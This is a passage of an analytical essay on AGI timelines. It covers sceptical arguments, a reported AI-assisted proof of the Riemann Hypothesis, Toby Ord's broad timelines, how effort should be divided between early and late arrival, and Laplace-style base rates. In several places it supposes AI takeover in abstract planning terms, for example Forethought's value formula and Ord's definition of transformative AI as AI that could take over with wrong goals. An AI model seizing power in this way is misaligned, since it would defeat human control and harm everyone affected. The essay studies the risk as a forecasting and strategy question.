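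Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Gary Marcus both think AI systems lack a world model, which they would need to reach AGI. A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what its actions would do. LeCun argues that text is a poor source for one, and that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest language models were trained on. He also argues that a model which writes one word at a time has some chance of going wrong at each word, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. Marcus often cites chess, where language models that could recite the rules still made illegal moves.

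LeCun's argument that errors ruin long answers now looks weak in any field where a model can detect and correct its mistakes. His argument about sight and action is harder to dismiss, because much of what people learn from handling objects was never written down.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has provided the best test so far of whether AI can originate ideas. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. Shapira (2026), in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate*, linked to an analysis by Timothy B. Lee and Kai Williams, who argued that the problem suited AI's strengths. *Is This the Singularity?* reports that in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem,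 a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

The most informative case is the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis implies that the error stays small for numbers far too large to check by counting. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

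The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reviewers also used two tools to compare the theorem with the library's standard statement of the hypothesis, because a valid proof of a subtly different theorem would not have settled it.

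The certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his library also proves a generalised version, and he expects a further extension with more time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the argument. That may change, because Zvi Mowshowitz reported on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the argument from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

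No checker can establish who had which idea, which is what matters most here. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he began in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes in more detail what he credits to Claude. In the simpler setting, a classic argument uses a property called multiplicity, for which the ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested building a substitute from a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expects this step to astonish mathematicians. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and he announced the proof in the week the company's shares began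 trading, so his account of the credit needs more confirmation than the theorem does.

If the account is right, it is hard to call Claude's step copying. Theta lifts and the classic argument were both in the literature, so a defender of Benson-Tilsen could reply that Claude only combined them, but much good human mathematics also combines known tools. The claim that language models can't originate ideas now seems either false or dependent on a standard of originality that few human researchers would meet. Benson-Tilsen could hardly accept such a standard, because he thinks even children do most of their learning originarily.

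The proof is weaker evidence against a narrower version of his claim. Mathematicians can test a proposed proof line by line, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Nobody has an equivalent test for a new concept of intelligence or a good novel, and Mowshowitz still calls AI writing remarkably bad. The result doesn't clearly refute Marcus either. He has long recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols, and a language model whose work Lean checks is arguably such a combination.

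Still, the speed of progress counts against the sceptics. A participant in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* said it would not be that surprising if AI solved the Riemann Hypothesis within five years, which was a bold claim at the time.

### Agency, perception and physical skill

Ege Erdil argues for later dates because he thinks the abilities AI has gained so far were the easier ones for machines, and that a worker needs many others. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was much easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like one-year-olds. Erdil notes that most of AI's milestones since 1950 have involved complex reasoning, including chess and Go, so he wasn't very surprised when language models learned to reason too.

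In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does "around 2045". Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation company Mechanize, was about five years more optimistic. Besiroglu reasoned that AI had gained a major ability roughly every three years over the previous decade, first game playing, then language, then abstract reasoning. He said several others might still be missing, including coherence over long periods, agency, and a full understanding of images and sound.

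If one new ability arrives every three years, three more would take until about 2034. But each earlier ability had also required about a thousandfold increase in computing power, and Besiroglu thought computing power could grow only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before data centres and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. That would be enough for about one more ability. This estimate is crude because nobody knows how many abilities are missing or whether they arrive one at a time.

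Patel objected that turning a text predictor into a chatbot took perhaps 1% more computation, and so did teaching it to reason, so agency might take equally little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because in 2015 a company would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of data and years of engineering before that last 1% would have had any effect. Erdil added that AlphaZero had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, until people tried to apply it to mathematics and got poor results.

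Erdil's best example was the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could give a fairly decent answer to a player who was stuck in Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but when it played the game itself, it got stuck there for 48 hours. It had the explicit knowledge but didn't act on it. Erdil thought AI would be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but he expected little to follow from that, because nobody's whole job is to book flights. Even travel agents spend most of their time on other things, and outsiders tend to underestimate how many skills a job involves.

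Erdil and Besiroglu also made claims that later events could test. Erdil said AI was still very far from being able to play an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI finished such a game without tutorials in its training data. He also said that $500 billion in revenue for OpenAI would be a big surprise, but $100 billion would not. Revenue so far therefore doesn't count against their view.

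According to Patel, in November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel also reports that Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040. That is at least five years earlier than his old date for remote work, and the change is larger if "full automation" includes physical jobs. Erdil himself says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is now about whether better AI, with a fixed supply of computing power, could make ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance.

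One of the most careful sceptics now expects AI to pass a test that he considered distant 19 months earlier, but he has moved his median forecast by only a few years. These views are consistent if he thinks AI still lacks many other skills. His position would be less persuasive if AI still lacked as many skills after passing each test as it did before.

AI's mastery of new games is also still a prediction. Patel himself lists how quickly people master them as one of the key differences between humans and current AI.

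Physical skill matters less for the 2029 question than for Erdil's dates, because AGI concerns cognitive work. An AI that can't fold laundry could still count as AGI.

### Reliability

A system can have every necessary skill and still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, made this argument in an October 2025 interview with Patel and put AGI about a decade away. In 2014 he had a perfect ride in a self-driving car from the company that became Waymo. The company needed years more before it could carry paying passengers without a driver, and it still serves only some cities.

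Karpathy calls the work of turning a demonstration into a reliable product a "march of nines". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three, and he thinks each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before. In his roughly five years at Tesla, his team added two or three nines.

Forecasts for self-driving cars were often much too early. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Elon Musk promised almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away.

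Some arithmetic shows what a march of nines would mean for AI agents. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Then

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the model's 50% time horizon. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On this assumption, H was about nine hours, and the same models could manage 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes. To do three-hour tasks at 99%, the horizon would have to grow 22-fold, or about 4.5 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen in early 2028. Each further nine requires another tenfold increase in the horizon, which takes 13 months, so 99.9% would come in the spring of 2029.

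The formula is simpler than METR's measured curves, and the doubling time could change. But it fits Karpathy's claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and it suggests that the forecast for 2029 depends on how reliable AGI must be. A requirement of 99% would not delay AGI for long, but 99.9% would rule it out before 2029 even if the fast trend continued.

People aren't 99.9% reliable at most long tasks. They notice errors, ask colleagues and try again, and an AI can do the same when a mistake shows up before it causes harm. A programmer can run tests and discard code that fails them, but a self-driving car can't undo a collision. In the Riemann proof, Claude's failed attempts did no damage. Karpathy anticipated this reply and said that serious software resembles driving, because one bad line can expose the personal data of millions of people.

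He is probably right about deployed products, but less so about research code inside an AI company, where most mistakes only waste time or computing power. His argument is therefore better evidence against reaching AGI that can do every job by 2029 than against reaching an Automated Coder by then.

More intelligent models aren't always more dependable, either. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 post, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse on many forms of usefulness, and he kept mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but such setbacks would be rare if reliability were improving steadily.

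### Invention and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the development of products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Diffusion is usually the slowest of the three. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan defended their view against Kokotajlo on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* podcast (2025), which summarises his position as AI being powerful, but controllable and slow to reshape society.

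None of this means that AGI won't exist by 2029. A company could build it in 2028 while most hospitals and law firms were still working out how to use the previous model. Narayanan and Kapoor have some doubts about early dates, because they think developers have to learn part of what a job requires from real use, and safety concerns often restrict that use. But they mainly dispute that the effects would be sudden. In a joint essay in November 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, but that it would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

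Forecasts that depend on how quickly AI is adopted can be mistaken for forecasts of AGI. Before the 2025 interview, Erdil discussed timelines with Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055–2060 as his median for the year US economic growth exceeds 5%. That is at least ten years after his date for an AI able to do all remote work, and slow adoption could explain part of the gap.

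One reply is that AI is spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* included the observation that adoption was going extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared so far. AI companies' revenue supports this, although customers can buy a great deal of AI before they reorganise around it. But in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus pointed in mid-2026 to employers who had boasted of cutting staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Some executives blamed AI's limitations as well as its cost. Where those limitations were the cause, better organisation would not have fixed the problem.

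This evidence is hard to interpret, because a company may keep its translators either because the AI is poor or because its managers are slow to adopt it. AI companies are a clearer case because they have early access to the best models, strong reasons to use them, and employees who can rebuild their own work around a new tool in days. The early scenarios also require much less diffusion than an economic transformation would, since automated research can begin inside a single company. If the leading companies still depend on human researchers at the start of 2029, slow diffusion will be a poor explanation.

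## The case for a wide range of dates, and what it means for planning

Automated research might bring AGI before 2029, or one persistent weakness might delay it for decades, and the evidence so far rules out neither. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks the right response is "broad timelines", a probability distribution spread over decades.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within about three years and another 10% that it takes more than a hundred. He was speaking in mid-2026, so his chance of it arriving before 2029 is a little under 10%. His milestone is more demanding than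 AGI, though, and he thinks people can already reasonably argue about whether today's best systems count as AGI.

### Why the range should be wide

The first of Ord's two reasons is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster who puts nearly all her probability on a few years has to assume that peers who predict other dates are almost certainly wrong, even though they may well see things more clearly than she does. Many of them come from other fields and know things she can't judge.

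The simplest way to act on this advice is to average the forecasts. Weighting Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% equally gives 35%, and adding Benson-Tilsen's 4% lowers the average to about 25%. The average is crude because the three are forecasting somewhat different events. A broad distribution also doesn't determine the chance for 2029. Ord's own probability for that year is less than half the average, and someone could put 30% before 2029 and still spread the rest over a century.

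His other reason is that the forecasters themselves have broad distributions. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's most likely year for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after 2050. Ord divided the same forecast by US presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. By November, Kokotajlo's chance for "before 2029" was above 50%, so his forecast now supports Ord's point less strongly.

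Ord's own median falls as late as 2038 partly because he, like Todd, sees work whose results are hard to check as a serious obstacle. To learn to run a café by trial and error, for example, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Some knowledge also takes calendar time to acquire. Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant graduate, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. He guesses that the system might need anything from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If larger training runs haven't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he would take that as a sign that AGI needs new concepts, which could take much longer. He nevertheless says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

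A commenter on Ord's argument objected that his milestone is too vague to forecast. Ord's examples of what would count include AI that could take over, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technology. These could happen years apart, and each is hard to recognise. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, and it is hard to tell whether unemployed people are permanently unemployable.

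Ord accepted that the examples are vague and that one could happen without the others. He replied that he wants to know the deadline for either solving alignment (the problem of giving AI the right goals) or stopping AI development, and that forecasting a precise milestone would not give him that date. If he forecast the year when AI can do 99% of remote jobs, the date would depend heavily on the last 1%, some of which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

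His reply justifies using a vague milestone for planning, but it doesn't help anyone check the forecast afterwards. Ord's distribution is probably also wider because of uncertainty about what he is forecasting.

### What Ord infers

Ord warns governments not to treat experts' uncertainty about the date as permission to assume whichever date is convenient, or as a reason to wait for better evidence. That evidence probably won't arrive until it is too late for anything but crude measures. He compares the problem to a volcano near a town, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan because there may be no time for anything else, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

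He thinks most governments do too little about early arrival. He worries that many people who already work on AI risk make the opposite error by planning as if AI were certain to arrive soon.

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from one of today's leading companies, under the present US president. By 2035 the president will have changed at least once, an investment bust may have removed some of those companies, and unemployment may have made AI a major political issue. US export controls might also have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Ord concludes that people should be more open to policies that couldn't pass today and less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge. He also recommends spending less time on daily AI news.

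A wide range of dates also makes long projects easier to defend. Ord gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have much effect. A new book therefore keeps roughly 80% of its expected value, though he once thought it was too late to write another. A slow project often beats the alternatives by much more than that 20% loss. Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, has grown to more than 10,000 members in 17 years, which gives it thousands of times the effect of his own donations. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of early AI.

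He thinks people can specialise in different periods, as long as someone is working on each plausible one. Someone whose ten-year project becomes obsolete in year three may still have made the right choice given what she knew.

### Whether effort counts for more if AGI comes early

When people choose which dates to prepare for, they have to consider leverage as well as probability. Leverage is the amount of good that a given effort does if AGI arrives at a particular time. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that most people should focus on early dates because leverage is higher there. If AGI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. The danger is also greater, so good work can prevent more harm. People can also target their work more accurately, because they probably know which companies, methods and politicians will be involved.

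In a post on Multiplier, Trevor Levin applies these arguments to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. He supposes that the degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or for five years with it at 1.4 times the effectiveness, and the two options come out equal (5 × 1.4 = 7).

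Levin then replaces the single date with a distribution of important decisions about AI, some before the technology arrives and some after. Greenblatt endorsed a rough version of this distribution. Levin multiplies each share by a guess at leverage, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed leverage | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
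| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, the degree wins narrowly, by 63 to 60. Up to 2036, starting work now counts towards 60% of the decisions, while studying first counts towards 45% but has 1.4 times the effect. With leverage, starting now scores 87 and studying first scores about 60. Any leverage above 1.2 for the years before 2029, far less than a factor of three, would favour starting now. But Levin took his multipliers from a survey about a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong.

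Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the assumption that leverage is higher in early worlds for everyone. It separates two ways of improving the long-term future:

value of preventing AI takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover

value of improving the future = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

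Greenblatt's arguments mostly concern the reduction in the chance of takeover, but the value of the future could also depend on when AI arrives. Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if companies fully automate AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. But Forethought rates arrival by 2045 below both earlier dates, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

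Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can meet that standard, and that they should concentrate on early dates. Funders often can't, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. The money and people available can also grow in the meantime. At the 10–25% annual growth that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, they would increase two- to sixfold over eight more years. For people trying to improve a future without AI takeover, such as by preventing coups, Forethought thinks leverage is probably highest if AGI is more than ten years away. Greenblatt has more sympathy for a similar argument than for any other objection, though he doesn't currently accept it.

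Forethought describes its note as rough, and its estimates of the value of whole futures can't be much better than guesses. But the distinction between kinds of work doesn't depend on those estimates. For example, a threefold advantage for worlds where AGI arrives early might be right for a safety researcher but not for a foundation.

The most dangerous scenarios aren't necessarily the ones where work helps most, either. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2023 that if AGI came within five years, everyone would die, because nobody would have solved alignment. On that view, alignment research would make almost no difference if AGI came that soon, and he advised people who couldn't help in five years to work on things that would help in 20 or 50.

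### Dividing effort between early and late worlds

Suppose a group divides its work between worlds where AGI arrives before 2029 and worlds where it arrives later, in proportion to probability times leverage. If p is the probability of early arrival and L is the leverage in early worlds relative to late ones, then

share of effort for early worlds = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

With p at 20% and L at 3, this is 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43%. With p at 50% it is 1.5 / 2, or 75%.

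| Chance of AGI before 2029 | Share if leverage is half as high | Share if leverage is equal | Share if leverage is three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 43% |
| 35% | 21% | 35% | 62% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 75% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that leverage can matter about as much as the date. With threefold leverage, raising the forecast from 20% to 50% adds 32 percentage points to the early share. Raising leverage from equal to threefold while the forecast stays at 20% adds 23. Two people who agree on the forecast could therefore still want very different budgets if they disagree about leverage.

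Proportional division is a simplification. If every extra hour did as much good as the last, the best plan would be to put all the effort into whichever worlds had the larger product of probability and leverage. With L at 3, those are the late worlds when p is below 25% and the early worlds when it is above. Splitting makes sense because people do the most useful projects first, so returns diminish. The proportional rule is exactly right if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the best early shares are 36% and 90%, so the forecast matters even more.

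The formula also treats each piece of work as useful in only one kind of world, but Greenblatt expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete long-horizon research programme could also help if AGI arrives early, because people could direct capable AI to continue it. Without such a programme, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

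Lastly, the shares describe a whole field, so no single person or funder should copy them without looking at what others do. If the right share for early worlds is 43% and the field already spends 60% on them, the next person to join should work on late ones. Benson-Tilsen fears that funders ignore this. Even if they share a correct belief about when AGI will come, each may fund the few projects at the top of the same list. A project that would help in 30 years but not in ten then gets nothing, although it deserves some of the total. Researchers stop proposing such projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

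Ord suspects that the safety field puts too much of its effort into preparing for early dates, while Levin isn't sure that the current division of effort is far from the leverage-weighted division he proposes. Neither has a full count of who is working on what, and because such a count could be made, this part of the dispute may be easier to settle than the forecast.

### When the forecast changes a decision

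Suppose someone is choosing between a fast project that is useful whenever AGI arrives and a slow one that is useful only if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029. If she gives arrival by then a 20% chance, the slow project has to be at least 1.25 times as good as the fast one to be worth choosing. If she gives it 50%, the slow project has to be at least twice as good. If the fast project does three times as much good when AGI arrives early, these thresholds rise to 1.75 and 4. In that case, on either forecast, she should choose a slow project that is five times as good and reject one that is only 1.5 times as good. The choice between the two forecasts affects her decision only if the slow project is between 1.75 and 4 times as good.

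The value of a degree or a new organisation often depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought gives other examples: outreach to school pupils, support for junior political candidates, and developing an AI safety community in China all look much better if AGI is a decade or more away. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques and investments in today's leading AI companies look better if AGI is close. The forecast matters much less for someone who is already doing useful safety research and whose next best job is much worse.

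Greenblatt says people argue too much about exact dates. He thinks most decisions depend little on whether the median is six or 15 years away. He makes an exception for very early dates. If the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%, he thinks strategy should change substantially. He also thinks it is worth arguing hard when the chance of it happening within two years is above 25%.

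Erdil and Kokotajlo differ by about as much as Greenblatt's exception requires, over a period of about two years, though on a more demanding milestone. By Greenblatt's standard, then, their dispute is worth having. Benson-Tilsen thinks moderate differences also matter. Several funders have told him that AGI is coming too soon for them to support research on raising human intelligence through genetics, which would take decades. That decision depends heavily on whether the chance of AGI within 20 years is 90% or 40%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, attributes most of the remaining disagreement over risk and policy to timelines, even among people who expect AGI within about ten years.

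Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people have known enough to act for at least two years. She campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced AI, and argues that a strong policy shouldn't need revising with every new forecast. She has seen people abandon promising projects that would peak around 2029 for faster and worse ones, as if nothing achieved after their median date could count. This is a mistake even if their forecasts are right, because half the probability lies after the median and a project can do good before it is finished.

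Elmore's claim that the case for a pause doesn't depend on the date is convincing mainly to people who already think the risk is high. A pause has downsides, including delayed medicines, and if dangerous AI is 30 years away, a government could reasonably wait before accepting them. The date also affects how to campaign. Persuading the public over two elections is a sensible plan if dangerous AI arrives in 2035, but too slow if it arrives in 2027. One commenter replied to Elmore that most people who could take the most important actions don't yet expect powerful AI within the decade, and that careful forecasts have helped get their attention.

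Mowshowitz argues that a plan should work for more than the most likely date. On thezvi in November 2026, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He concluded that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A safety group that waited until 2030 to publish its first results would fail the first test, and one that spent all its money by the end of 2027 would fail the second.

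Mowshowitz's test seems stricter than Ord's advice, since Ord would let one person bet on a distant date. The two are compatible if the test applies to the combined plans of a government or a field, which can include both one person's ten-year project and another's emergency work. A company that builds AI has less excuse for specialising, because it will have to deal with AGI whenever it arrives. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027, which is why he wants more time.

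## Which base rates apply

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If one in ten comparable projects succeeded within three years, a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by the strength of her other evidence. The comparable cases, called a reference class, are hard to choose for AGI because nobody has built it before. Forecasters have to count something else, such as years of AI research, other ambitious technologies or old predictions about AI. Depending on the choice, the starting chance of AGI by the end of 2029 can be below 1% or as high as 30%.

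### Counting years without AGI

The simplest reference class is the years since AI research began, which most people date to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth. None of those 70 years has produced AGI. Dividing successes by attempts gives a chance of zero, but the same calculation would have given zero for every invention before it appeared.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better rule while asking how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it always has. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

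For several trials, a forecaster multiplies the chances of failure. After 70 failures, the chance of three more is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74, which cancels to 71/74. In general,

P(success within the next m trials) = m / (n + m + 1)

That is 3/74, or about 4%, for 2027 to 2029, and 2/73, or a little under 3%, if the deadline is the start of 2029.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from this calculation and then criticises it. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. With 64 failures up to 2020 and 16 more years to go, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He thought this much too high, because the same rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten. The figure for the first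 decade also depends on how long a trial lasts. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly ones. (The forecast for 2027 to 2029 stays at about 4% with monthly trials, because by now the long record of failure outweighs the starting assumption.)

Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% with a more sensible first-trial probability, 1/N. The formula becomes

P(success within the next m trials) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

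and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson favours a value of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate, and he chose it by looking at other reference classes. One consists of feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 such advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031, which makes AGI sound nearly due. But if N is 76, so that the chance of success within 75 years is 50%, the formula gives only 2% for 2027 to 2029. The 11 cases are also all successes, so they can't show how often a field fails.

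The choice of N matters more than the choice of starting year, as the two right-hand columns show.

| Start of the count | Reason to start there | Laplace's rule, 2027–2029 | With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Industrial Revolution | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 4% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | Brain-scale computing becomes affordable | 10% | 2.3% |
| 2012 | Deep learning takes off | 17% | 2.6% |
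| 2020 | GPT-3 | 30% | 2.8% |

Davidson tested the first three of these starting years. The case for a late start is that failures are evidence only if success was possible. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain uses, decades of failure on much weaker machines are weak evidence about the chance of success now. But a late start leaves so few failures that Laplace's answer depends mostly on his assumption of a 50% chance in the first year. Without that assumption, moving the start from 1956 to 2020 adds only about one percentage point to the estimate.

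### Counting growth instead of years

The effort put into AI has grown so much that a calendar year is an odd unit for measuring it. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, or in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI.

Suppose the computing power behind the largest systems has doubled 70 times since 1956, an invented but plausible number that averages one doubling a year. Companies have recently been increasing it about fourfold a year, or two doublings. If each doubling counts as a trial, three more years at that rate would contain six trials instead of three, and Laplace's rule would give a 6/77, or about 8%, chance of AGI in that time. Counting by compute assigns more probability to periods when compute grows quickly, so it raises the estimate for the late 2020s and lowers it for any later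 period of slow growth.

Defining trials by research effort can change the estimate even more. When Davidson applied the uncorrected rule with one researcher-year as a trial, it gave a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. That result requires about two and a half times as much research in the 16 years after 2020 as in the previous 64. With his central first-trial probabilities, the chance by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting compute. Starting the count in 2000 and using his high first-trial probability raised these to 12%, 25% and 28%. He weighted the versions by how plausible he found them, included a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

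If AI systems start doing research and each of them counts as a researcher, years of trials could happen in months. This complication matters more now than it did in 2021. A forecaster who expects this speedup gets a much higher base rate from the same formula, but her estimate then relies on her view of automated research and hardly at all on the historical record.

### What the count leaves out

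Laplace's rule counts only whether AGI arrived, so a year of rapid progress is one failure, the same as a year of none. The rule also gives the same 4% to every milestone that people have sought since 1956 and not reached. An Automated Coder gets the same chance as an AI that beats top experts at everything, even though almost everyone expects the Automated Coder sooner. Davidson acknowledges that his version is insensitive to small changes in the definition.

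The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic. If AGI requires several steps in order, the chance of finishing is close to zero at first, rises as the steps are completed, and falls slowly if the project drags on. Davidson tested models of this kind and found that, after a few decades, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. The estimates were close because the step-by-step models included no information about how many steps remained. Someone who knows that most steps are done, or that a hard one is left, should give a very different answer.

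Davidson left such knowledge out on purpose. He wanted to know what someone isolated since 1956 would reasonably believe if she knew only how much effort was going into AI and that it had not yet succeeded. He warned that this made his near-term figures too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were far from AGI. The evidence by late 2026 is much more favourable to early dates, so leaving it out could now make the figures too low.

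His model weakens the sceptical argument from seventy years of failure. If the annual chance of AGI started at 1 in 300, those years have lowered it only to 1 in 370. A forecaster can arrive at a very low probability only by assuming that AGI was extremely hard to begin with.

### Old predictions and surprise inventions

Another way to use history is to check how earlier predictions of AGI turned out. The writer Charles Platt joked that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. For instance, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil predicted it for the late 2020s, which also fits the pattern.

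Platt's Law is only a rough description. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it was far from the thirty-year rule. After the commenter removed all predictions later than 2100, a cutoff they admitted was arbitrary, the fit became tolerable and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

If people choose "a few decades" whatever the evidence, as Platt's Law suggests, their predictions deserve little weight. But a forecaster who has already counted 70 years without AGI would be counting the same fact twice by also counting the failed predictions, because every prediction of AGI before 2026 would have failed whether AGI was going to arrive in 2028 or in 2128. Platt's Law also doesn't describe the current forecasts with the earliest dates, which put AGI two or three years away.

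Forecasts that extend a technological trend have a better record, at least for the trend itself. In 1988, Hans Moravec forecast AGI in 2010, which depended on supercomputers reaching ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain, by about that year. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), they reached that speed in 2008, but people did not know how to build AGI with them, as Moravec had expected they would.

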